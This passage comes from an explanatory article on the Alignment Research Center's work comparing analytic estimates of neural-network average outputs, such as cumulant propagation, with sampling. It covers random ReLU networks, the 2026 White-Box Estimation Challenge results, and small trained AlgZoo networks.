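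The algorithms do badly in narrow networks, especially deep ones, and raising K can make the estimates worse. In some settings the variance-normalised MSE was above 10, more than ten times the error of a single random run. One would expect this from a series that is accurate only in the limit of large width, because when the sums are far from Gaussian, the next correction may be larger than the error it should remove. The algorithms lost to sampling with 8 hidden layers in a similar way, and Wu and colleagues expect a wider network to reverse that result.

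Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling improves on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. Using it as the baseline would leave most of the advantage of analysis with 2 hidden layers, but could remove much of it with 4, where the smallest gains over plain sampling are also around a factor of 10. The experiment did not include control variates, which might have narrowed the gap further.

Wu and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing the power cumulants and, for odd K, the extra number for cumulants of order K + 1 to test whether they were necessary. Without them, the error no longer fell as the width increased, and at width 256 the algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling. The result therefore depends on treating repeated neurons separately.

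Christiano and colleagues had already proposed a form of cumulant propagation in 2022, when they judged estimators mainly by coherence. ARC says it found the details that make the method accurate only because it had reoriented its research around beating sampling. This is ARC's own account, but the ablation confirms that the general idea would have failed the test without those details.

### Rare events

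Estimating low probabilities is a harder test of the same method, because they depend on the tail of a distribution. Wu and colleagues used networks of width 256 with 4 hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the mean output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They tested 205 random networks, grouped by the size of this probability, and used the factorised algorithm with K = 3.

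The algorithm used about as much compute as N = 5,695 random samples. For probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, or roughly two in a million, its relative error was under 30%. Relative error here is the root mean squared error divided by the root mean squared probability. Always guessing zero beats plain sampling on squared error at these probabilities, but its relative error is 100%, so it can't explain the algorithm's result. Plain sampling would need about 6 million runs, over a thousand times N, to reach a relative error of 30%.

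Three other methods help to show where the accuracy comes from:

| Method | How it obtains the statistics before the threshold | Final step |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulant propagation | deduces the mean, variance and third cumulant | Hermite expansion |
| Sampling with cumulant extrapolation | samples the mean, variance and third cumulant | Hermite expansion |
| Sampling with Gaussian extrapolation | samples the mean and variance | Gaussian formula |
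| Plain sampling | none | counts the events |

For probabilities below 1/N, the methods rank as they do in the table, except that answering zero beats plain sampling. The Gaussian method is about as accurate when it deduces the mean and variance as when it samples them, so most of its error comes from leaving out the higher cumulants. Cumulant propagation beats the hybrid that samples the third cumulant, so its deduced values must be more accurate for the same compute.

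Cumulant propagation beats the other methods until the probability is nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N. At small enough probabilities, no method is much better than answering zero. The comparison leaves out importance sampling, which did best in Wu and Hilton's experiments on language models. It therefore shows that deduction can estimate the probabilities of events far too rare for plain sampling, but not that deduction beats the best available sampler.

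### No explanation to find

As in ARC's other random problems, the explanation π is empty and the estimator needs only the weights, so these results only partly test the criterion. ARC compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, with training as the much harder inductive step.

The algorithm ignores high-order cumulants because they are small in a wide network with random weights, where each neuron adds up many unrelated contributions. But training can produce a pattern that appears only in high-order cumulants. Suppose ten neurons are each on half the time and any nine of them are independent, but the number that are on is always even. Every cumulant that involves nine or fewer of these neurons is the same as if all ten were independent. An estimator that stops at the fourth order would estimate the probability that all ten are on as 1/1,024, but the true probability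 is 1/512.

No amount of extra width would correct this estimate, and a general table of tenth-order cumulants at width 256 would have more than 10²⁴ entries. The single fact that the number of active neurons is always even is enough to correct the estimate. For a trained network, π would have to supply facts of this kind.

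## Deep random networks and the public contest

Cumulant propagation comfortably beats sampling on networks with 4 hidden layers of width 256, but its higher-order versions lose to sampling when there are 8 layers. ARC was confident that better methods existed, and in May 2026 it opened the problem to the public through the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, run with AIcrowd. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates its average outputs over Gaussian inputs. They may use any method, including sampling, and have language models write the code. The contest is therefore an open test of whether analysis beats sampling, although the organisers choose the networks, the compute budget and the scoring rule.

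### Three network shapes, one sampling budget

The contest has a warm-up round and two prize rounds, each with its own network shape. ARC left out the final linear layer of Wu and colleagues' networks, so the task is to estimate the average ReLU output of each neuron in the last layer.

| Round | Width × depth | Weights | FLOP budget per network | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 × 8 | 524,288 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 64,850 |
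| Phase 1 | 256 × 32 | 2,097,152 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 64,850 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 × 16 | 16,777,216 | 2⁴¹, or about 2.2 × 10¹² | 65,536 |

The last column depends on how the contest counts a multiplication followed by an addition. According to skibidi toilet, multiplying an M-by-K matrix by a K-by-N matrix counts as MN(2K − 1) FLOPs, so passing one input through a layer of width 256 takes 256 × 511 FLOPs, just under two per weight. At two FLOPs per weight, a forward pass in Phase 1 takes about 4.2 million FLOPs, and every round allows about 65,000 passes.

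Two other figures agree with this. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) puts the budget at about 1/15,000 of the billion runs used for the reference values. skibidi toilet measured a variance of about 0.042 per run on the Phase 1 networks, so 64,850 runs should have an MSE of 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) gives 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ for the contest's Monte Carlo reference.

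### What the scoring rule rewards

For each network, the grader multiplies the last layer's MSE by the share of the budget used, or by 0.1 if the program used less than a tenth. AIcrowd ranks entries by the average of these products, and lower is better. If a program exceeds the budget, the grader replaces its estimates with zeros and does not scale down the MSE. A single such failure produces an MSE of about 0.9, millions of times a good score, so careful entrants left some of the budget unused.

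If a plain sampler halves its runs, its MSE doubles and its multiplier halves, so its score stays the same. In Phase 1 it scores about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ whether it uses a tenth of the budget or all of it. Dividing this score by another method's score gives that method's gain over sampling at equal compute, as long as the method uses at least a tenth of the budget.

Methods that use very little compute get less credit than they deserve. Covariance propagation has a gain of 12 on the warm-up networks and uses under 1% of the budget, so its multiplier is 0.1. Its score is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is worse than plain sampling's score of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. To match sampling's score, a method that uses so little compute has to be as accurate as about 6,500 random samples, and covariance propagation is as accurate as 4,600. The leaderboard therefore compares methods at budgets between 6,500 and 65,000 passes and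 can't show whether analysis beats sampling at smaller ones.

### Structured sampling in the lead

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports the organisers' view that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The details come from participants. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), by the entrant jamesrahenry, surveys the public write-ups with the help of a language model. These write-ups are a self-selected sample, because entrants competing for the score prizes had a reason to keep their methods secret. One entrant counted 864 submissions that scored better than his own, nearly all of them undocumented.

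The table gives scores on the 50 networks behind the public leaderboard.

| Method | Score | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator trained on other networks, no sampling | 1.95 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.33 |
| Cumulant propagation with compressed fourth-order terms | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.39 |
| Plain sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| Sampling that skips predictable neurons | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 |
| Evenly spread directions | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 |
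| Both of these combined | 1.23 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 |
| Evenly spread directions with an analytic correction | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.1 |
| Evenly spread directions with heavy optimisation | 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.6 |
| Leading entry, method unpublished | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 35 |

The most successful published idea was to replace random inputs with evenly spread directions. Because the networks have no bias terms, only the input's direction needs to be sampled. Several entrants used 129 sets of 256 mutually perpendicular directions, arranged so that any two directions from different sets have an inner product of 1/16 or −1/16. With their negatives, these make 66,048 inputs. Averaging any polynomial of degree 5 or less over these inputs gives its exact average over all directions.

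On 100 new networks, skibidi toilet's version had an MSE of 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ and used 41% of the budget, a gain of about 6 over plain sampling. Each direction was worth about 2.4 random inputs, and running a direction took about 40% of the usual compute. Part of that saving came from dropping neurons that hardly ever fire. Another part came from Strassen's method, which a plain sampler could also use, so the gain of 6 overstates the value of knowing the network's structure.

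Like Sobol points, these directions contain no insight into any particular network. They also seem hard to improve on. The entrant kaileh57 published a computer-checked proof that, for infinitely wide networks of this depth, no other fixed set of at most 66,048 directions with non-negative weights can beat them by more than about 0.02%. According to skibidi toilet, 64% of the variance that remains after pairing each direction with its negative comes from polynomials of degree 6 and above. Handling degree 6 exactly would take nearly 2.9 million directions.

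Other entrants used analysis to decide where a sampler should use its compute. Team SOX first made a quick Gaussian estimate of how often each neuron fires. A neuron that almost never fires can count as zero, and one that always fires is just a weighted sum, so only the neurons in between need full treatment. When the entrant ely2sh tested each network on 1,024 inputs, the error barely changed as the cut-off for dropping a neuron rose from 1 firing to 8, but it doubled at 16.

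Hybrids went further by correcting the sampled answer. Team Puffi deduced the average activations at layer 9 and compared them with the averages in its sample to measure how unrepresentative the sample was. The program then used a fitted linear map to estimate the resulting error at the last layer, and subtracted most of that estimate from the sampled answer. This method, a control variate, takes only part of its answer from deduction. It reduced the MSE by 17.6%, with a 95% interval from 7.8% to 26.3%.

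The entrant mliston found that the accuracy of the deduced averages limits such corrections. With almost exact averages, a correction at layer 24 removed 45% of the error, and corrections at later layers removed more, because those layers are more closely related to the output. With deduced averages, corrections at later layers did worse, because deduction is less accurate there.

All these scores are provisional. The 50 public networks seem to have been unusually easy, and skibidi toilet's entry scored 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ on them but about 1.07 × 10⁻⁷ on the new networks. The organisers also had to deal with flaws in the compute accounting, and they removed two anomalous entries from the top of the leaderboard. The current leading entry has an MSE about a fifth of that achieved by the evenly spread directions, and its author hasn't explained how.

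We also shouldn't give too much weight to the number of teams that arrived at the same 66,048 inputs. jamesrahenry reports that language models ran most of the experiments behind the later write-ups, and one entrant suggested that the teams' solutions were alike because the models led them to similar approaches.

### Why depth hurts cumulant methods

Part of the reason is that depth makes sampling easier. Each ReLU layer brings the outputs for different inputs closer together in direction. In a very wide network, the outputs for two perpendicular inputs have a cosine of 0.32 after the first layer and 0.83 after the eighth. The final output therefore depends less on which input is drawn. The variance of a run is about 0.17 at depth 8 and 0.042 at depth 32, so the same number of samples gives about a quarter of the MSE at depth 32.

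Covariance propagation has an MSE of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ at depth 8 and 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ at depth 32. Its error only slightly more than doubles, but the number of samples needed to match it falls from 4,600 to 500, mostly because sampling has lower variance at depth 32.

The analytic errors also accumulate. The entrant hyojun_kwon found that an error in the estimated means passes from layer to layer almost undiminished, so the final estimate includes errors from all 32 layers. Higher-order versions start out more accurate but get worse faster as depth increases. In Team Puffi's tests, the error grew roughly as depth^2.7 when the method tracked cumulants up to third order (K = 3) and as depth^4.1 when it tracked them up to fourth order (K = 4). Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the error by about 6 for K = 3 and 17 for K = 4.

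Compute is another obstacle, because the amount the factorised algorithm needs grows with the square of the depth. When skibidi toilet ran ARC's method with K = 3 on networks of the Phase 1 shape, the estimate was as accurate as about 5,800 samples but took three times the budget, or nearly 200,000 forward passes. With K = 4, hyojun_kwon's run used up 61.5 gigabytes of memory at depth 16.

Cumulant propagation also relies on neurons being only weakly related to each other. Team SOX found that neurons near the firing threshold tend to cross it together, which a method that treats each neuron separately misses. This tendency grows stronger in deeper layers.

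The method's errors partly cancel, so correcting only its worst quantity can make the final answer worse. When the entrant trim_qewas replaced the estimated variances in a tuned analytic method with the true ones, the final answer became 8.5 times worse. The entrant pscamillo had more success with a cruder repair, multiplying the final estimate of a Gaussian method by 0.992, which reduced its MSE to about a third. Another entrant later arrived at almost the same constant, but nobody has derived it from the equations, so it is not an explanation.

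Trim_qewas also measured how good analytic methods could become. Supplying the exact means and covariances at every layer gave a score of 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, and adding each neuron's exact third and fourth cumulants gave 8.2 × 10⁻⁹. *A technique census of Phase 1* treats these results as proof that the approach could not have won, but trim_qewas compared them with a leaderboard that still included the anomalous entries. The second score is less than half the present leader's, so it would be good enough to win. Real analytic methods score far worse because nobody can deduce the intermediate statistics accurately enough.

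Team Puffi made some progress on that problem with a second entry, which did not sample the network. It described the fourth-order cumulants with at most four shared patterns instead of a full table. On 30 test networks, its MSE was 77% lower than that of ARC's method with K = 3 and 48% lower than with K = 4, and it used about 1/200 of the compute of the K = 4 version. Its MSE was still about eight times that of evenly spread directions.

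### Where analysis and sampling break even

Wu and colleagues found that analysis beats sampling on wide, shallow networks, but the contest showed that it loses on narrower, deeper ones. To find where the advantage changes, a contest entrant, jamesrahenry, compared an uncorrected analytic method with plain sampling at five widths and seven depths. The measurement is unofficial, and at the larger depths it used 48 networks for each combination of width and depth.

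| Width | Depth at which sampling catches up |
|---|---|
| 64 | below 24 |
| 128 | about 24 |
| 256 | about 32 |
| 512 | between 32 and 48 |
| 1,024 | 48 or more |

At the Phase 1 shape, the typical ratio of the two errors was 1.04, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.38. jamesrahenry wondered whether the organisers had deliberately placed the problem on the boundary. But sampling is well ahead on the leaderboard at that shape.

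The two results are compatible because they apply to different compute budgets. The grid appears to match compute by giving the sampler twice as many runs as the network is wide, which is 512 runs at width 256. The contest allows about 65,000 runs, which makes sampling 127 times as accurate as it is with 512, while the analytic method gains nothing from the extra compute. The figures for covariance propagation agree with the grid. At depth 32, it is as accurate as 500 samples and takes about as much compute as 385.

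With a fitted correction, analysis beats sampling at small budgets. If multiplying by 0.992 also reduces covariance propagation's MSE to a third, the estimate is as accurate as 1,500 samples, about a fourfold gain over sampling at equal compute. The score does not reflect this advantage. Whether analysis beats sampling on a deep random network therefore depends as much on the budget as on the network's shape. The matching sampling principle requires a match at every budget.

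### An estimator trained on half a million networks

The entrant keenanpepper, who listed the language model Claude Opus 5 as a co-author, tried to learn the analytic method from examples. The estimator works through the network layer by layer without running it on any input. At each layer it keeps the means, the second moments, a reduced set of third-order cumulants and some extra numbers whose meaning is determined by training. keenanpepper trained it on 499,000 random networks whose average activations were known, adjusting all 32 steps together.

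The resulting estimator had an MSE of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, equivalent to about 2,800 samples, and scored three times worse than plain sampling. keenanpepper later discovered that deleting the attention mechanism at the centre of the design changed the predictions only in the fifth significant figure, although the mechanism accounted for 61% of the compute. Without it, the estimator would have used roughly as much compute as 3,300 forward passes, so it would have nearly matched sampling at equal compute. That figure excludes the compute for training and for the 499,000 sets of known averages.

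When keenanpepper replaced the trained estimator's intermediate estimates with the true values, the final answer got worse. The later steps had apparently learned to compensate for the errors of the earlier ones.

### Phase 2 and ARC's expectation

For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, saying they wanted to make cumulant methods more competitive. They also required all computation to go through the official FLOP counter. Submissions close on 17 October 2026. AIcrowd was still re-evaluating Phase 1 on private networks when it announced the new round, and a participant in the discussion says winners will be announced on 15 November. A search in early October 2026 found no final results or prize decisions for either phase.

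By a rough calculation, the new shape could make covariance propagation as accurate as about 24,000 samples. At width 256, it is worth 4,600 samples at depth 8 and 500 at depth 32, so perhaps 1,500 at depth 16. Raising the width to 1,024 should cut its squared error by a factor of 16. If a method that uses little compute still receives a multiplier of 0.1, covariance propagation would beat plain sampling by a factor of nearly 4. The best published samplers in Phase 1 beat plain sampling by a factor of 7 or more, so analytic methods would probably need to improve further to win.

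In Phase 1 of the contest, every published method that beat plain sampling ran the network on many inputs, although ARC had said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. This result doesn't refute ARC's prediction, because entrants had only six weeks and may not have found the best possible algorithm. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle either, because the principle allows a constant factor and the best purely analytic score in the table is about 2.5 times worse than plain sampling's. But because no contest could refute ARC's prediction, the theorems on wide networks also give it little support. At present, anyone who needed these averages in practice would use a sampler.

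The score prizes are a fairer test of whether a method beats sampling than the prize for the best algorithmic contribution, because they depend only on accuracy and compute on networks that the entrants have never seen. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour new mechanistic ideas and give less weight to heavy sampling and fine-tuned constants, so a method can win the algorithmic prize while losing to sampling.

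## Trained networks

All the networks in the contest have random weights, so entrants didn't have to explain anything a network had learned. There is much less evidence on trained networks, and the most detailed comes from very small ones. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. ARC has spent by far the most time on the networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

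These networks are recurrent, meaning that they read the list one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. After reading a number x, the network updates a vector h of hidden activations:

h ← ReLU(Ah + bx)

The matrix A and the vector b are weights. After the last number, the network multiplies h by an output matrix to get a score for each position, and its answer is the position with the highest score. The numbers are independent standard Gaussians, so none of the difficulties with real data arise.

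| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | none that competes |

### Ten parameters

The smallest of the three networks reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and should choose the position of the smaller one. ARC first rescales the hidden neurons, which doesn't change the network's output, so that b becomes (1, −1). Suppose x₀ is positive. After the first step, the first neuron holds x₀ and the second holds 0. After the second step, they hold

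- first neuron: ReLU(x₁ − px₀)
- second neuron: ReLU(qx₀ − x₁)

where p and q come from the trained weights, p is between 0 and 1, and q is at least 1. The first neuron favours position 0 and the second favours position 1.

If x₁ is greater than qx₀, only the first neuron is active and the network chooses position 0. This is correct because q is at least 1, so x₁ is the larger number. If x₁ is less than px₀, only the second neuron is active and the network correctly chooses position 1. Between these limits both neurons are active, and the difference between the two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers calculated from the weights. The network would always be right if a₀ and a₁ were equal. Training made them equal to within about 1 part in 2,048.

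The same reasoning works for negative x₀ with the neurons swapped. The plane of possible inputs therefore divides into six wedges, and the network can make mistakes in only two of them. The mistakes lie in thin slivers between the line x₀ = x₁ and the network's actual boundary, a₀x₀ = a₁x₁. A discrepancy of 1 part in 2,048 tilts the boundary by about 1/4,096 of a radian, so the two slivers together cover about 1/2,048 of a radian. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, and a full circle is 2π radians, so the error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

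A sample of fewer than 13,000 runs will usually contain no more than one mistake. Sampling needs about 52,000 runs to bring its typical error down to half the error rate, and 1.3 million to bring it down to a tenth. ARC's estimate takes a few operations, and it would be accurate to within rounding error if it used the exact values of a₀ and a₁.

Part of this advantage comes from the network being almost perfect. Guessing 100% accuracy without any analysis would be off by only 1/13,000 and would do as well as about 13,000 samples, just as answering "zero" does well for rare events. The deduction is better than the guess because it also gives the error rate. Adding noise to the weights would make the difference clearer, since the guess would stay at 100% while the deduction would account for the changes in a₀ and a₁.

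ARC also considers the network fully understood by the standard of surprise accounting. The analysis shows that setting p and q to 1 would improve the network by removing the wedges where it makes mistakes, and ARC has built a network by hand with these values that is always right. But ARC describes the analysis as "pretty 'brute force'" even at ten parameters. The method amounts to checking the wedges one by one, and the number of such regions grows exponentially with depth.

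### Thirty-two parameters

The next network has three inputs and four hidden neurons. It already has too many regions for ARC to accept a complete check as an explanation, so the analysis relies on approximate symmetries.

If the two neurons in the ten-parameter network had mirror-image weights, reversing the signs of both inputs would swap the neurons and the scores. This symmetry would halve the compute, because opposite wedges would have the same coefficients and only three of the six would need checking. If the weights were only nearly mirror images, checking three would still take half the compute, but the answer would be slightly wrong.

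ARC produced two estimates for the 32-parameter network. They use different amounts of compute because they rely on different symmetries. To measure their squared error, ARC added noise to the weights and averaged over the resulting networks. ARC reports that the estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling and that it "more-or-less" fully understands the network, although it is less sure of the second claim. Its analysis also led to a hand-built network with 99.99% accuracy.

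Sampling is hard to beat on such a small network because each run takes so little compute. One run takes roughly 150 FLOPs, so an analysis that takes 15,000 FLOPs has to be as accurate as an estimate from 100 runs, which is typically off by 1.2 percentage points. Checking even a modest number of cases can use up that budget. A rough match is therefore an achievement, but people put considerable effort into finding the symmetries of this one network, and the comparison doesn't include that effort.

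### 432 parameters

With 16 hidden neurons and ten numbers to read, the third network has far too many regions to check. ARC instead looked for groups of neurons with a recognisable job. Neurons 2 and 4 form a small circuit that is nearly isolated from the others. When the network reads a number x, they change approximately as follows:

- neuron 2 ← ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)
- neuron 4 ← ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

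If the list begins 0.5, 1.2, 0.8, neuron 2 takes the values 0, 0.5 and 1.2, and neuron 4 takes the values 0.5, 0.7 and 0. Their sum is 0.5, then 1.2, then 1.2 again, which is the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it. (If every number so far is negative, the sum is 0.)

Three more neurons build on this circuit. Neuron 7 subtracts the newest number from the running maximum. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves the number just before the newest out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. These maxima help with the task because leaving out a position lowers the maximum only if that position holds the largest number, and the lowered maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC extended this idea in a hand-built network with 22 hidden neurons, which computes the maximum with each of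 the ten positions left out and is 99% accurate.

This is more than most interpretability work establishes about a network, but it doesn't lead to a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that don't separate into small circuits. ARC also hasn't matched most of the trained network's neurons to those of the hand-built one, so it can't assume the two work the same way. Finally, the descriptions of the five neurons are approximate, with larger errors for the more complex neurons, and ARC hasn't worked out how these errors affect the estimate.

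The hand-built network's accuracy of 99% is 3.7 percentage points away from the trained network's, so using it as an estimate would be about as accurate as taking 33 random samples. Guessing 100% without any analysis is as accurate as taking 20 samples. To match 10,000 samples, an estimate has to be within about 0.2 points. ARC's understanding explains how the network gets most answers right, but a good estimate of its accuracy requires knowing how often it gets them wrong.

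The methods for random networks don't fill this gap either. Wu and colleagues' theorems cover wide networks with independent weights in each layer, but this network is narrow and reuses its weights at every step. The Alignment Research Center expects that even recurrent networks with random weights will be much harder than random MLPs. Recurrent networks can in principle carry out any computation, so interesting structure is much more likely to arise in them by chance.

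### ARC's challenge and two attempts

ARC has challenged other researchers to design a mechanistic method that matches sampling's squared error on the 432-parameter network at equal compute. It provides five more networks with the same architecture, on which a good method should also work. ARC would consider success a major research breakthrough. It expects a solution to combine the analysis of individual neurons with the checking of cases used on the smaller networks, and to do most of this by algorithm rather than by hand.

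At least two readers of the AlgZoo post have made progress on the network. One found that the activity of four neurons closely fits a linear formula in the two largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This extends ARC's description to another neuron, but the reader fitted the formula to observed activations and understood only part of how the weights produce it.

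The other reader, Keane, found that the network reaches 100% accuracy if every input except the two largest is set to zero. In this simplified case, the pattern of active neurons is quite stable after a large number arrives. Once the pattern is known, each step is a matrix multiplication, because ReLU leaves active neurons unchanged and sets the others to zero. The matrices for the steps can then be multiplied into a single matrix and analysed with linear algebra. There is a different matrix for each of the 90 possible placements of the two largest numbers in the list.

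Keane's method is closer to a deduction than a formula fitted to activations is, because it combines the actual weights. But the simplification sets the eight smaller numbers to zero, and an estimate of accuracy needs them. If the network is always right when they are zero, all its mistakes on ordinary lists depend on them. Even a perfect analysis of the simplified case would then give an estimate of 100%, which is no better than the blind guess. The next step would be to work out how often the smaller numbers affect the comparison enough to change the answer. Keane's comments on the post don't include an estimate of accuracy or a comparison with sampling.

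### A random layer and a trained layer

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also tried to extend its theory from random to trained networks by training only one layer. In the setting it described in 2025, the network has a very wide hidden layer and a single output. The first layer's weights are random, while the second layer's can be arbitrary or come from gradient descent on a target function. The output is an activation function applied to the weighted sum of the hidden neurons. The task is to estimate the average output over Gaussian inputs at least as efficiently as sampling.

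With a trained v, the largest cumulants may be the high-order ones that cumulant propagation drops. Suppose training has made f(x) very close to x₁x₂x₃, the product of three of the inputs, and the last activation function is ReLU. The true average output is then 0.254. f has mean 0 and variance 1, so a Gaussian approximation gives 0.399. The third cumulant is 0 and the fourth is 24, and correcting for the fourth with the formula used for random networks lowers the estimate to 0. The sixth cumulant is 3,000, and including it raises the estimate to about 5, so each correction moves the estimate further from the true value.

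ARC's alternative is to describe f itself. A polynomial of high enough degree can approximate f, and it can be written as a combination of Hermite polynomials in the inputs. The coefficients of degree d form a tensor, a table with d dimensions, each of length n₀. ARC labels these tensors with the Hebrew letter shin (ש). For the product of three inputs, the only nonzero coefficients are in the degree-3 tensor, in the entries for inputs 1, 2 and 3, so a single fact about the network replaces an endless list of cumulants.

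The explanation π would consist of these tensors. ARC says π has room for all the tensors it needs as long as the estimate has to match fewer than n₁ samples. With 100 inputs and a million hidden neurons, for instance, the tensor of degree 3 has a million entries, the same as the number of weights in the second layer. When v comes from gradient descent, ARC believes the tensors can be learned alongside it.

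This approach doesn't quite fit the formal principle. ARC treats W as the random context c, and the principle doesn't allow π to depend on c, but the tensors describe f, which depends on W as well as v. The approach makes more sense as a version of train-and-explain in which W is part of the training run, because an algorithm that follows the training of v also has access to W.

Even with the tensors supplied, the estimator has to turn them into an average. It can do so by calculating the cumulants of f, each of which is an infinite sum. Each term in the sum multiplies copies of the tensors together and adds up the results over shared indices. With suitable scaling, the variance is just the sum of the squares of all coefficients except the constant one, but higher cumulants involve many more ways of connecting the tensors. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, sampling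 is slow enough that the estimator can approximate the sum by brute force in the same time. For a layer that is merely large, ARC was still looking for efficient ways to calculate the terms and to recognise which ones are negligible.

When ARC described this work in 2025, it had made substantial progress but had neither a complete solution nor an experimental comparison with sampling. It thought the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling, because it would probably be complex, but might also be faster on typical networks. The setting is also narrow, because ordinary training changes every layer.

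### Training a network on the estimate

Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation during training, where the weights start random and gradually acquire structure. They used distillation, which trains a student network to copy the outputs of a teacher network. The teacher was a random ReLU network of width 16, the student had width 8, and both had 4 hidden layers. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs over Gaussian inputs.

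Ordinary training estimates this loss by running both networks on a batch of random inputs, then adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. In what Wu and colleagues call mechanistic distillation, covariance propagation provides the estimate instead. They treat the teacher and the student as two halves of one network that receives the same input twice, so the covariance matrix also records how the two halves vary together. For a teacher output A and a student output B, the loss follows from

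E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The resulting formula is differentiable with respect to the student's weights, so gradient descent can reduce the estimated loss without running either network on any inputs.

Wu and colleagues gave ordinary training 36 random inputs per step so that each step would take about as much compute as a step of mechanistic distillation. Both methods ran for 256 steps, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. Mechanistic distillation worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

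Wu and colleagues offer two possible reasons. First, their method has good accuracy guarantees only for random networks, and the student becomes less random as it learns. Second, sampling errors partly cancel over training because each batch of 36 inputs has new noise. The analytic estimate has no noise, but it is biased. If the bias points the same way at every step, it accumulates, and the estimator can train a worse network even if it matches sampling at each step.

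This result provides little evidence about how the criterion applies to networks that do something useful. The teacher's weights are random, so the student learns to imitate an arbitrary function, and both networks are tiny. Wu and colleagues kept them small partly because the learning problem can be difficult with a much wider teacher. They present the experiment as a proof of concept, and it shows that an estimate deduced from the weights can guide training.

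### Splitting the weights

Wu and colleagues suggest extending their method to partly trained networks by treating the weights as the sum of a random part and a structured part, which training has selected to reduce the loss. The idea borrows from a dichotomy between structure and randomness that Terence Tao has described in several mathematical problems, including the study of patterns in the primes. Cumulant propagation already handles random weights, so an explanation would need to describe only the structured part.

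A simple case shows why this could work. Take a 256-by-256 matrix of random weights with variance 2/256, and suppose training adds the same small pattern to every row, multiplied by a different scale for each row. The pattern and scales are only 512 numbers, while the matrix has 65,536 weights. Suppose also that the change stretches inputs that match the pattern by a factor of 3. If the numbers in the pattern are all about the same size, and so are the scales, each weight changes by only about 0.012, while a typical random weight is about 0.088. The change would be hard to notice in any one weight, but it affects inputs that match the pattern more than the random part does, since the random part stretches a typical input by a factor of only 1.4. An estimator that treated all the weights as random would miss this effect, but could correct for it if given the 512 numbers.

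Real training is unlikely to separate the weights neatly into a structured part and a random part. Subtracting the initial weights from the final ones gives the total change, but some of that change is noise from the random choice of training examples. The structured part also depends on the random part, because gradient descent builds on whatever useful features the initial weights happen to contain. The theory for random networks requires the remaining weights to be independent of the structure, and here they can't be treated that way. The same kind of problem appears even when only the second layer is trained, because training adapts v to the particular W.

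Wu and colleagues expect that an estimator would need the training history to identify the structure. The train-and-explain version is based on the same assumption. They leave the details to future work and report no experiment that splits the weights of a trained network.

### Related methods for trained networks

Other researchers have developed covariance propagation for different purposes. Several works that Wu and colleagues cite use it to estimate how an uncertain input, such as a measurement with some error, affects a network's output. This is often easier than averaging over all inputs, because when the uncertainty is small, most neurons stay either active or inactive across the range of likely inputs, so the network is nearly linear there.

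The work of Fischer and colleagues (2022) is closer to ARC's. According to Wu and colleagues, Fischer's group explains how to propagate cumulants through an MLP and uses the method to train small networks, including on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They start from separate cumulants for each class of image, such as the mean and covariance of all the images of a 3. This partly addresses the lack of a formula for real inputs, but it replaces the images with a summary. Covariance propagation would give the same estimate for any two sets of images with the same means and covariances, even if the network's outputs on them were very different.

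In 2026, Kuang and Lin published a version for residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. Their method assumes that the neurons' inputs are Gaussian and calculates the covariance between two neurons exactly under that assumption, whereas Wu and colleagues use only the first term of a series. The difference is negligible in wide random networks but could matter more after training. For two standard Gaussian inputs with a correlation of 0.9, the first term underestimates the covariance after ReLU by 24%. Kuang and Lin's method still relies on the Gaussian assumption, which fails badly in the example with the product of three inputs.

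Wu and colleagues discuss the methods in these works but don't report how any of them compares with sampling at equal compute. Successfully training a network with an analytic estimate doesn't show that the estimate passes this test, because a biased estimate can still give gradient descent a useful direction.

### What is missing for language models

Applying the criterion to a language model would require several things that don't yet exist, including cumulant formulas that cover products of activations. The formulas in Wu and colleagues' work apply to networks in which each neuron's activation depends only on the weighted sum of its inputs, but attention in a transformer multiplies activations from different positions in the text. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center listed transformers with random weights as a possible future project.

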